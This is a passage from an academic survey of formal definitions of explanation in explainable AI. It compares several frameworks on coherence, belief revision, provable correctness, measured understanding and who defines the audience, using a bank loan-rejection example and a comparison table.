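A small budget can let a false explanation succeed. If the applicant believes the half-true rule and checks three of the other seven records at random, she has a 4/7 chance of missing the one that contradicts it. If she instead concludes that "the computer has its own criteria", no decision will ever contradict her, even in an unlimited search, because that belief predicts nothing specific. Coherence therefore needs a second condition, that the mental model makes specific predictions. Jacovi and colleagues describe prediction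 as the goal of explanation, but the test they state is the absence of contradictions.

### Adding to what the recipient knows

Another approach represents the recipient's beliefs as logical statements. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a framework in which the recipient has a model M of the system and beliefs B about the situation, but can't derive the observed behaviour T from them. An explanation X is whatever makes T follow when the recipient adds it to B.

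Suppose the applicant knows the bank's rule but believes that her sister has signed as guarantor, so she can't derive the rejection. "Your file contains no guarantor" corrects her belief, and the rejection then follows. The framework calls an explanation that contradicts a belief "counterfactual", which is not what the word means elsewhere. "The bank rejected you" would also satisfy the definition, because any statement follows from itself. The definition therefore needs a rule against restating what the recipient wants explained, and another against adding false statements. Like Halpern and Pearl's set K, the definition also requires someone to know what the recipient believes.

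Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, want a definition that could support technical standards. The four earlier definitions they compare all refer to a recipient's understanding or interpretation, but none mentions correctness. Under their own definition, information is an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps a typical member of a target group understand the subject, in a given context and for a given goal. This improves on the earlier definitions because it excludes false statements as well as true ones that don't help the group understand.

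Leue and colleagues consider the proof requirement achievable because developers can derive explanations from models of the system, but they concede that models of its surroundings can't be completely correct. Logical definitions require proofs that no one can yet produce for large neural networks. Careful tests can provide good evidence about such a network, and it seems wrong to say that a well-tested account explains nothing. A definition could require an explanation to be true but allow the evidence for it to vary in strength.

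The measurement requirement, by contrast, is vague. Leue and colleagues count someone as understanding a matter if they have at least one relevant ability, and these abilities range from recognising content to designing it. An applicant who can only repeat the bank's reason might therefore qualify. A stricter measure would be how much better applicants become at predicting the model's decisions. The bank could test this on a sample of applicants, as long as it also reported how many learned nothing, since an average can hide them.

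### Who describes the audience

The table applies the four requirements to the main definitions in this section.

| Definition | Reference set | What terms refer to | Changed conditions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance with the three other conditions | all possible inputs | fixed by a sound translation | covers changed inputs, but not changes in the world | compare the person's predictions with the outputs |
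| Annotations with full coverage | not specified | left to each hypothesis | only if the hypotheses are specific enough | any method the audience accepts |
| Coherent mental model | contrast cases, which the recipient can explore | not fixed, so people may fill gaps wrongly | yes, if the mental model makes predictions | search for contradictions within a budget |
| Provably correct and measurably helpful information | not specified, though the context could include it | depends on the models behind the proof | not required | a proof and a measure of understanding |

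The framework of Barbiero and colleagues comes closest to meeting all four, but it treats the user's vocabulary and way of reasoning as fixed. None of these definitions lets the applicant decide how the bank describes her, even though that description affects whether an explanation passes. If the bank named credit analysts as its audience, a page of coefficients might be enough. If it assumed that applicants can handle only one reason at a time, it could leave the guarantor out of the explanation.

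The audience can also affect the standard of proof. Merry and colleagues accept any method of verification that the audience considers adequate, by analogy with scientific peer review. This works for scientists, who share methods for catching errors, but an applicant might accept a letter because it sounds confident. It is safer to let the audience determine the wording, level of detail and choice of alternatives, but use the same test for truth for everyone. For example, the half-true rule is wrong about (1, 0, 1) even if every applicant finds it convincing.
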